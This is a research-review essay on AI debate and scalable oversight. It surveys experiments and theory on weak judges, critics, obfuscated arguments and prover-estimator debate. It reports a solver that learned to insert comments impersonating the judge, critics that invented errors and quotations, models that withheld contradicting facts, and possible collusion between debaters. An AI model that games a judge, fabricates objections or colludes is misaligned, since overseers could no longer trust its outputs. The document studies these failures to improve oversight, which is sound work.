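Language models can fail to share information even when they aren't rewarded for winning. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of models 65 problems in which each member knew some facts that the others didn't. In one problem, four agents choose where people should go in an emergency. One agent knows that a river is just below the level of a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release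 water, so they can rule out the bridge only by combining these facts.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single model with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The agents didn't know that their information differed, and they often agreed on an answer before sharing the important facts. Discussion alone can therefore fall far short of the perfect pooling that Young assumes. The problems were selected to be hard to solve without sharing information, so the figures don't measure how often groups would fail on ordinary tasks.

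Requiring every agent to disclose all its facts at the start removed most of the failures. On 18 of the problems, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-4.1 groups reached 80.0% under a less demanding rule, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts per round and give a reason to doubt the leading answer.

On three problems, instructing one agent in a group of four to dissent raised accuracy from 23% to 49% with GPT-4.1 agents but lowered it from 89% to 31% with Gemini-2.5-Flash agents. The groups had no judge and no prize for winning, so the results are evidence about whether models share facts but provide little evidence about whether a judge would catch a lie.

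Some experiments also support the idea of a withholding threshold, although for opinions rather than private facts. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) model a group in which only a few agents have the right answer. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c, and if it does, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. Open disagreement corrects mistakes at a net rate g. The correct minority grows if (1 − c)g is greater than ca, or equivalently if c is below g/(g + a). If g is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is about 55%.

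In tests with nine models, groups gained less from discussion as their rate of withholding rose relative to this threshold. When Mansuri and colleagues made agents always go along with the majority, the gain almost disappeared. Forbidding agents from doing so increased the gain for only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public as in private. Models that reasoned before answering were often willing to voice disagreement, but they shared facts that supported their own answer and withheld facts that contradicted it.

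## Debates with a weaker opponent or critic

An opponent protects a judge only if it notices an error and the judge recognises the error once it is pointed out. Either step may fail when the opponent knows little more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests both steps on problems with known answers. A proposer model solves a problem, a second copy of that model acts as critic, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The critic decides for itself whether the solution is right and then gives its reasons, unlike a debater with an assigned side. The comparison condition is consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution.

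The problems were 976 programming-competition tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the next grid exactly. The judge could see the full problem and solution, so the critic's only possible advantage was skill.

### What makes a critic useful

If 90 out of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has 90% accuracy but catches no errors. The paper therefore uses macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (how often the judge is right when it applies that label) and R is recall (the fraction of solutions of that type that it finds). The judge that accepts everything gets 0.95 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

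The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1 in each of five pairings. The last two columns, from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, show how often the judge worked through the solution itself instead of relying on the speakers.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
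| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the last two pairings, any benefit was too small for the experiment to detect, at most about three to five points.

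Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, they accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with the proposer's defence alone, and rejected correct ones about as often. Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected correct solutions too readily. When it saw the critic's opening as well as the solution, it accepted 33 points more of the correct solutions than when it saw the solution alone, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

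Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure in detail in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same experiments. In the success, a programming task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs, found that it worked and accepted it. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested testing n = 3 and s = 3, where the total has to be at least 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

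In the failure, gpt-oss-120B wrote a program that worked for every n from 1 upwards but not for n = 0. The critic correctly identified the problem. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks with a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. Models checked solutions better than they produced them in all five pairings, so that ability alone isn't enough. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it scored about the same as a judge who saw only the solution, and therefore had little information to add.

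Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the comparison can't show which condition matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. With only five pairings, a random ranking would put the three successful ones on top one time in ten.

A further test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives stronger evidence for the first condition. The researchers kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair but replaced the judge with a model the same size as the critic. With the new judge, macro-F1 without the critic rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while macro-F1 with debate stayed at about 0.83 or 0.84. The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, which suggests that a critic helps much less when the judge could have found most of the errors itself.

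Other changes did not substitute for a skilled critic. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which mainly made the smaller Qwen3.5 judge reject correct programs. Removing these warnings raised its score without a critic from 0.69 to 0.77. Adding a second consultant that defended its own solution made no clear difference with one Qwen pair and lowered the score by 5.6 points with the other.

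Rebuttals made almost no difference either. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Their scores were within three points of the critic's, so they were largely adopting its opinion. Adopting the critic's opinion is safe when the critic is trying to be right. These critics were not rewarded for getting a solution rejected, so the results don't show what would happen if they were.

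### When a stronger debater meets a weaker one

In the Qwen, Gemini, Claude and gpt-oss experiments, the critic was as capable as the proposer, but Khan and colleagues ranked their debaters using matches that often paired a stronger debater with a weaker one. Each match covered 291 QuALITY questions, and the debaters swapped sides so that each argued once for the correct answer and once for the wrong one.

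In the most lopsided match, Claude 2.1, which revised its speeches after criticism, beat a basic version of GPT-3.5-Turbo 86.5% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Claude defended the correct answer in half of the debates. Even if it won all of those, it must have won 73% of the debates in which it defended the wrong answer. The judge's overall accuracy in this match was therefore at most 63.5%.

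A better judge didn't protect the weaker debater. Claude won less often when weaker models judged the same transcripts, with a win rate of 78.7% under Claude 2.1 and 70.5% under GPT-3.5-Turbo. Weaker judges are more erratic, which pulls every result towards 50%, so the lower win rates may not show that they were better at resisting the stronger debater. But the ability to recognise good arguments can lead a judge to the wrong answer when the debater defending it argues much better.

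These matches show that a large gap between opponents can badly damage a debate. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, but their debates were between copies of the same model. A developer who improved only one side could therefore make the judge less accurate, even though improving both sides equally would help.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between the judge and the debaters. They gave models ratings like those of chess players, in which a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then had models play four oversight games and rated them separately in each.

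In the debate game, the judge oversees both debaters. More capable models were better judges on three of the four question sets, but as debaters they were not noticeably better at misleading a judge. This result is hopeful, though each set had only 20 questions.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work if each model supervised a slightly stronger one. Every link must succeed, so a chain of two links that each work 72% of the time succeeds about 52% of the time. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors hidden in computer code, and 9.4% for stopping a simulated AI escape.

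Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than having no debate at all, because a judge can win half of all debates by tossing a coin. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher success rate overstates how much safer it is. As the gap widens further, the estimate for debate settles at about 50%. This estimate doesn't measure how much of an advantage one debater needs over the other to defeat the judge, because the gap in this game is between the debaters and the judge.

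### Less skill or fewer facts

Neither Khan and colleagues nor Engels and colleagues tested debates in which one debater had access to more facts than its opponent. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost to Claude although both had read the same story and could quote any passage from it. Weaker debaters had the evidence they needed but failed to use it, and according to Khan and colleagues, they invented more quotations and repeated themselves more often.

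An opponent who hasn't read the decisive passage has a different handicap from one who lacks skill. A less skilled debater might find the passage with more time, or by writing several drafts and picking the best, but even a skilled debater can't quote a passage it never receives. It can still attack weak reasoning or point out that the other side has offered no evidence for an important claim. So we can't infer from the results on skill whether a gap in facts would do more or less damage than a gap in skill.

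None of the experiments discussed here isolates the effect of one debater knowing more facts than the other. Researchers could do so by having two copies of one model debate a story, with one copy reading all of it and the other only part. They would need to report results separately for debates in which the better-informed copy defended the wrong answer, because the judge then depends on the less-informed copy. Averaging these with debates in which the better-informed copy was right could hide the harm, since its extra knowledge helps the judge in those debates.

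### What copies have in common

Self-play between copies of one model avoids most of these mismatches, and training that improves one side also improves the other. But the copies also share errors, which neither is likely to expose.

For example, suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers to 100 questions. A critic whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and who misses 30% of errors, leaves 6 undetected. A second such critic reduces the number to about 2. Suppose instead that the critic is a copy of the model, and that half of the 20 errors come from misconceptions they share. The copy misses all 10 of those and 30% of the rest, leaving 13 undetected. A second copy cannot reduce the number below 10. Replacing the copy with a critic from a different developer might therefore catch more errors than adding several copies, even if the new critic were somewhat weaker.

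The results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* fit this concern. When critics were wrong, they mostly accepted bad solutions, especially on the logic puzzles, and seldom invented objections to good ones. Most errors on those puzzles came from adopting the proposer's view of the problem. This doesn't prove that shared misconceptions caused the errors, because a critic from another model family might also have accepted a plausible solution. All five judges also came from the same developer as their critics, so the experiments don't include an outsider for comparison.

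Copies may also differ in how well they argue for their assigned sides. Carro and colleagues, cited in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that models argue more effectively for what they already believe. This helps the judge when the model's belief is true, because the copy assigned to lie argues badly, but when the belief is false, the copy defending the truth argues less well. Self-play can therefore look most reliable on questions the model would have answered correctly anyway.

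In an extreme version of this problem, Khan and colleagues found that models assigned to defend a wrong answer sometimes conceded, even when instructed not to. A judge who sees one side concede will nearly always choose correctly, but that success doesn't show how the judge would do against a debater that kept defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to improve debaters using their win rate across both sides rather than the judge's accuracy, which more frequent concessions would inflate.

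Equal ability also doesn't guarantee that the copies will oppose each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They hope to start debate training before a model is inclined to collude, and to use rewards that discourage it from learning to do so.

### Training a critic to win

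Rewarding a critic for persuading the judge encourages it to find real errors, but also to invent them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained one model as both solver and critic in debates about competition mathematics. The solver wrote a solution, the critic wrote a critique, and a weaker model, acting as judge, voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The critic therefore gained from every vote against the answer, even when the answer was correct.

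The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. In a comparison run with no critic, the solver soon began to win votes without solving the problem, by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The solver trained with a critic rose to 74.7% accuracy and stayed close to that level. The solver trained without one peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while a solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability is more useful than the small two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

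The critic had to improve along with the solver. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn gave results no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. This is the experiments' closest evidence on what happens when an opponent falls behind during training. Because the critic stays the same, the solver may learn which errors the critic misses as well as which arguments persuade the judge.

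But a critic that learns can also become too strong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that when critiques had no length limit, the critic exploited the judge and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic and solver ran on the same weights, but the critic had an advantage. The judge tended to favour long arguments, and the critic could tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver had to write one that would withstand any attack.

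A limit of 50 to 150 words restored the balance. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. The researchers accept some of this behaviour because they compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who must argue a case whatever the facts. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer. But they concede that a limit strict enough to stop the critic's tricks may also stop it from explaining a subtle error.

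Instructions had little lasting influence on the critic. Some told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. By the end of training it almost never conceded, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. Developers therefore can't assume that a critic that is honest when first tested will stay honest after training rewards it for winning.

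Debate length mattered more here than in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Brown-Cohen and Kenton weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made false claims, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution or saying that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply didn't help. This suggests that rebuttals are useful mainly when critics make false claims that judges can't check. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' tests had no incentive to make false claims, so there was less for a rebuttal to correct.

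Another test separated the critic's ability to recognise errors from its ability to persuade. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers used the correct answers to train it as a classifier, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict. As with gpt-oss-20B, a critic may have the right answer and still fail to convey it. The researchers suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy, for the critic to learn from them.

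Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this grew worse during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that the starting model, a version of Qwen3, could already solve most of the problems, which were easier than those in their own experiment. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long the model could reason.

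The difference in difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. If a solver is right 95% of the time, an honest critic can win only about one debate in twenty, so the main way for a critic to win more is to invent errors. When the solver is right only half the time, a critic can win far more often by finding real errors. If this explanation is right, the danger of a dishonest critic would grow as the solver improved, and a rule that kept the game balanced early in training might stop working later. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's runs remained stable at about 75% accuracy, but that doesn't show what would happen at 95%.

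### Asking the models to agree

A judge who can't follow a debate might do better if the speakers settled the question themselves. In Jiang and colleagues' method, two models start with different answers and both try to find the correct one. In each round, they look for the crux, the specific premise or step behind their disagreement, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives a verdict.

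On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with standard debate, in which neither side may change its answer. A judge guessing at random between a right answer and a wrong one would do about as well as the judges in standard debate.

Jiang and colleagues show mathematically where the improvement can come from. Suppose one of the two models starts with the correct answer. After discussion, both are right in 50% of cases, both are wrong in 30%, and they still disagree in 20%. A judge who accepts any agreement and otherwise tosses a coin will be right 60% of the time, despite contributing nothing. Their theorem requires the models to be reasonably well calibrated, so that they are usually right when confident.

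They also show that when the models nearly always agree, accuracy depends mainly on the models and hardly at all on the judge. They present this as an advantage for weak judges. It also means the judge provides very little oversight, and its verdict can be trusted only to the extent that the models change their answers for good reasons.

The method assumes that both models are honest. Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest model would leave their method and debate similarly vulnerable, but under their rules debate seems likely to hold up better. Suppose a model with private information defends a false answer and never concedes, while its honest partner is persuaded 40% of the time. A judge who accepts every agreement and tosses a coin in the other 60% of cases will be right 30% of the time. In a standard debate, the honest model could not concede, so the same judge would toss a coin every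 time and be right half the time.

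## Arguments whose flaw cannot be located

Two equally skilled debaters with the same facts can both know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often create this situation on purpose. The paper called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

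### The 2020 physics debates

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions, such as ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, in front of judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges were careful readers who still needed help from the debaters.

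Dishonest debaters could avoid precise answers and steer the debate away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers responded with stricter rules that required each debater to break its argument into subclaims. The debate then moved to one disputed subclaim, which was broken down in the same way. This continued until the dispute was simple enough for the judge, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

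These rules work if the honest debater knows which subclaim is false. In the arguments that caused trouble, it could see that the conclusion was wrong, but at each early branch it couldn't tell which side contained the error without going through every claim. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they had been studying.

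The judge couldn't identify these arguments by their length or complexity, because honest arguments were long too. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters also assigned such similar probabilities to the final claims that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

The evidence consists of worked examples and does not include a failure rate. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so some of the arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

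### One false step in a thousand

To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a subclaim that would support its answer and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it.

Suppose the false answer is that a bridge will hold, and the subclaim is a technical statement about its steel that neither debater can quickly check. The debater defending this answer must now defend both the statement and the claim that, if the statement is true, the bridge will hold. Exactly one of these is false, the first if the statement is false and the second if it is true, but nobody knows which. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each claim again in a similar way, giving four claims of which exactly one is false, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false.

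If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and a judge who checks 100 has a 1 in 10 chance. A judge who began at even odds on whether the argument was flawed, checked 100 steps and found nothing wrong should still put the chance of a flaw at 47%. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical, because every step the judge checks is right while the opponent insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Even a judge who was 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps should be only 37% sure that they were all correct.

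Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For instance, if an odd number n is prime, then 2 to the power n − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For 15, the remainder is 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without identifying 3 or 5 as factors. But there is no known efficient way to factor a number as large as RSA-2048.

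A dishonest debater can therefore claim that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. If it could reliably identify the false claim at every stage, it would have factored the number.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that errors in its proof would be much easier to find than prime factors. If the opponent then found no errors, that would count in the honest debater's favour. In the physics debates, the honest side had no such explanation. Drawing conclusions from an opponent's silence protects the judge in debates about a hidden story, but it fails here because even a capable opponent may be unable to name the flaw.

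### When the author doesn't know either

Some debaters do know where the flaw in their argument is. If a debater chose the two primes itself and showed its opponent only their product, the gap between them would be the familiar kind, where one side knows a fact the other doesn't. The opponent could close this gap by reading the debater's notes or internal activations, and questioning a separate copy of the debater might also reveal the hidden fact.

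When the debater who made an argument knows no more than its opponent about where the flaw is, there is no knowledge gap between them to close. The debater's notes don't show where the error is. Reading its activations might reveal that it doesn't believe its own conclusion, which would be useful to a developer but still wouldn't give the judge a false step to examine.

This is also why disclosure doesn't help against an obfuscated argument. An opponent who hasn't read the decisive page of a document can win once it gets the page. But in an obfuscated argument, the honest side already has all the information and lacks the computation to find the error. The liar needs only one more round of splitting to double the number of places where the error could be, so giving the honest side twice as much time only restores the previous odds.

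### Knowledge that nobody can argue for

A related problem is that a model may know the right answer but have no usable argument for it. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. For example, a physicist may distrust one way of setting up a problem because similar attempts have turned out messy. The slinky question, where people could see what the spring did but not explain why, was a small example.

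A model may have learned thousands of patterns that it can't justify. In a debate, it could have to defend a true answer with a long argument built from simpler ideas, and its own understanding might not help it find errors in that argument. Eliciting latent knowledge is the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including things it can't justify. Barnes and Christiano suggest that debate is suited to step-by-step reasoning, so developers may need ways to trust how models generalise from data.

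*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems will probably surpass people more by learning facts about the world that people haven't learned than through raw computation. Its example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The most general form of that problem is thought to be intractable, so AlphaFold has probably learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

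### Writing out every step

The first fix is to ban unexplained claims. In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater should need little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements should stay fixed however long the solution is.

In the simplest version, one debater writes out its whole solution in steps that a person could judge. The opponent names one step it thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. A single error in a 1,000-step argument is then no longer a problem, because the opponent can go through every step and predict how a person would judge it.

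People don't always agree, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose a debater is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because it has a clear flaw. The debater must also estimate how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

Small errors could still add up. If every estimate in a 1,000-step solution is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, the final answer could in principle be completely wrong. The guarantee therefore depends on K, a measure of how sensitive the answer is to such errors. If no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K, and the constants in the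 published protocol are so large that even with K equal to 1, a single disputed step would need millions of judgements. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the number of judgements grows, but not for planning how many to collect.

The main restriction is that somebody must be able to write down the whole argument. This defeats the liar in the factoring example, who would need a step for every possible factor. It also excludes true answers whose human-readable justification is too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post on the same research, considers a model that has learned an efficient shortcut whose human-checkable version is about as long as the model's entire training data.

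Expanding only the disputed part of a solution would take less work. If a solution has 1,000 steps that only the model can follow, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can follow, the full version has a million steps. A debate that expanded only one disputed step would need about 2,000. But the opponent has to choose which step to expand, and in an obfuscated argument it can't tell which step is flawed.

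The 2024 post suggests letting the opponent test whether the first debater can solve the kind of problem it claims to have solved. In the factoring case, the opponent could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of the debater which range contains a factor. The opponent already knows the answer, so it can expose a bluff. This requires test problems that have known answers and look just like the real ones, and the post gives examples from cryptography where nobody can produce them efficiently. The debater could also admit that it can't solve the test problem but insist that it solved the original. When a commenter raised this objection, the reply was that there was no useful way yet to define when two problems are similar enough for the admission to count against the debater.

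Brown-Cohen and colleagues support doubly-efficient debate with proofs, one of them checked by computer, but they report no experiments with models.

### Estimating instead of locating

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) announced a method in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. The original proof contained a mistake in its definition of a stable argument, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, July 2026) corrected.

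One model, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover labels this probability too high, too low or about right, and breaks its claim into a few subclaims. The estimator then gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the original claim. The prover gains points in proportion to the change if the probability moved in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if it moved the other way.

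The prover then chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. As before, the prover gains if it named the right direction and loses if it didn't, by an amount that depends on how far the estimator was from the person's verdict. The prover also starts with a reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Later rounds carry more weight, so an estimator can't gain by lying early and correcting itself later.

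A small example tree has a true claim at the top and three true pieces of evidence below it. The claim holds if at least two of the three are true. For this tree, the paper's formula gives a weight of 0.44 to the starting reward, 0.67 to the comparison between rounds and 1 to the human check. The table shows what an honest prover earns on average against four estimators.

| Estimator's probabilities | Starting reward | Comparison between rounds | Human check | Total |
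|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 100%, each piece 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Claim 0%, each piece 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claim 0%, each piece 100% | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Claim 0%, exactly two pieces false, chosen at random | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The estimator's goal is a low total, so its best strategy is to be honest. In the last row, its estimates are consistent only because it gives each piece a probability of 33%, and the person's verdict reveals the error.

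Now suppose the claim holds only if all three pieces are true. The estimator can say that the claim is false and that exactly one piece is false, without saying which. Each piece then has a 67% probability of being true, the story is consistent, and the honest prover earns only 0.33. The estimator now gains by lying. With 1,000 pieces, the estimator could give each a probability of 99.9%, and the honest prover would earn 0.001.

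A dishonest prover with an obfuscated argument does slightly worse. Suppose one of the argument's 1,000 pieces is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives the same probabilities as before. If the prover picks a piece and says that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of zero. The estimator has defeated the argument without finding the flaw, but the honest prover also earned almost nothing with 1,000 true pieces, so the method rejects both arguments.

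Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small errors about the subclaims can't greatly affect the main claim. More exactly, if the probability of each subclaim is wrong by at most some amount, the probability of the main claim is wrong by at most ρ (rho) times that amount. In the example, ρ is 1.5 when two of the three pieces are enough and 3 when all three are necessary. If the main claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of a large number of studies do, ρ is 4.

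A developer could adjust the weights to allow for a fragile argument, but this would shrink the honest prover's reward to 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. If an argument is split once into 1,000 pieces that must all be true, the reward is one millionth, which is too small to train on.

The guarantee has two parts. If the honest prover's argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim that might come up, it earns at least this reward whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator, using not much more computation, that limits the prover's average reward to the honest reward multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. In the example with three pieces, a prover that is right 70% of the time could average about 0.31, compared with 0.44 for one that is always right. This limit doesn't require stability,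 so an unstable argument can cause the method to reject a true answer but doesn't let a dishonest prover earn more than the limit.

The estimator is the weak point in practice. The theorem shows that a suitable one exists, but the procedure in the proof uses the true answers, which nobody has. The estimator must also suit the particular prover it is used with, and the bound on its size grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. Going from three subclaims to ten multiplies one factor in the bound by about two million.

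In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems fair for arguments such as long proofs, where one mistake invalidates the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention another possible solution for mathematics, in which debaters supply proofs that a computer can check and use debate only for claims that need human judgement.

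### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for the same class of stable arguments. One debater breaks its claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using weights it calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from that subclaim. A person judges the final claim.

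Suppose a debater claims that most of 99 papers support a theory, and lists 66 that do. If most papers don't support it, at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed, so checking one at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a false entry. If the debater had listed only 50 papers, a single wrong entry would leave the list short of a majority, and the opponent could win by pointing it out.

The advantage is greater in a deep argument. Suppose every claim rests on three subclaims and holds if at least two are true. Ten rounds of splitting produce 59,049 final claims. If the main claim is false, at least two of its three subclaims must be false, as must at least two of the three below each of those, and so on. At least 1,024 final claims are therefore false, and a random path through the argument reaches one at least one time in 58. About 170 runs give a 95% chance of catching the lie. If every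 claim needed all three of its subclaims, a single false final claim could make the main claim false, and the same confidence would take about 177,000 runs.

In general, each run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. In the example with ten rounds, any such method would need at least 52 judgements to be right 95% of the time. They call their method instance-optimal because this limit applies to each particular argument. Beating the limit would require another assumption about human judgement, or a way to use the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the first debater.

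This method improves on prover-estimator debate by working for each question separately instead of on average, and by making honesty each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how the argument fits together, so it could know much less about the subject than its rival and still protect the judge. The honest debater still has to find a stable argument and answer its subclaims correctly, and the final human judgements have to be right. Li and colleagues report no tests with models.

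A judge may not need an opposing debater if the argument is robust enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They designed methods in which a single model proves its answer to a checker. One type works when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. If a false answer requires at least 10% of those judgements to be wrong, 44 random checks will find an error 99% of the time. The full method must also stop the model from changing its claims after it learns which judgements will be checked.

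Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would reduce random mistakes, but wouldn't help on questions that most people get wrong in the same way. Their results, too, are purely theoretical.

### Leaving the verdict open

Under Bowman's version of debate, a judge who can't tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one can leave the debate undecided. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* presents this rule as a way to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments. The judge also weighs the whole debate instead of a single disputed point, so some questions take an extreme amount of work to settle and others may be impossible to settle.

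Letting the judge leave a debate undecided works only if the judge can recognise an incomplete case. This is easier than finding the flaw, but it can still be difficult when an obfuscated argument looks complete. If a loss deducts a point and an undecided debate leaves the score unchanged, a debater with the wrong answer also has a reason to make the debate too complicated to settle. The judge would make fewer mistakes, but might stop learning anything about hard questions.

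The experiments in the 2023 update didn't test this option. Models based on Claude 2 argued for two answers to questions about a story the judge couldn't see, and the judge had to choose one. Training raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with about 67% for a judge who saw no arguments. Obfuscation was unlikely to arise because the debaters never saw each other's arguments and the stories were short enough for either debater to check a claim against the text.

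### Whether models learn to play honestly

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained models. They used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on questions from QuALITY, the set of story questions used in most debate experiments. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. They trained the estimator in every round and the prover in every fifth, so that the estimator could keep adapting to the prover, as the theory requires.

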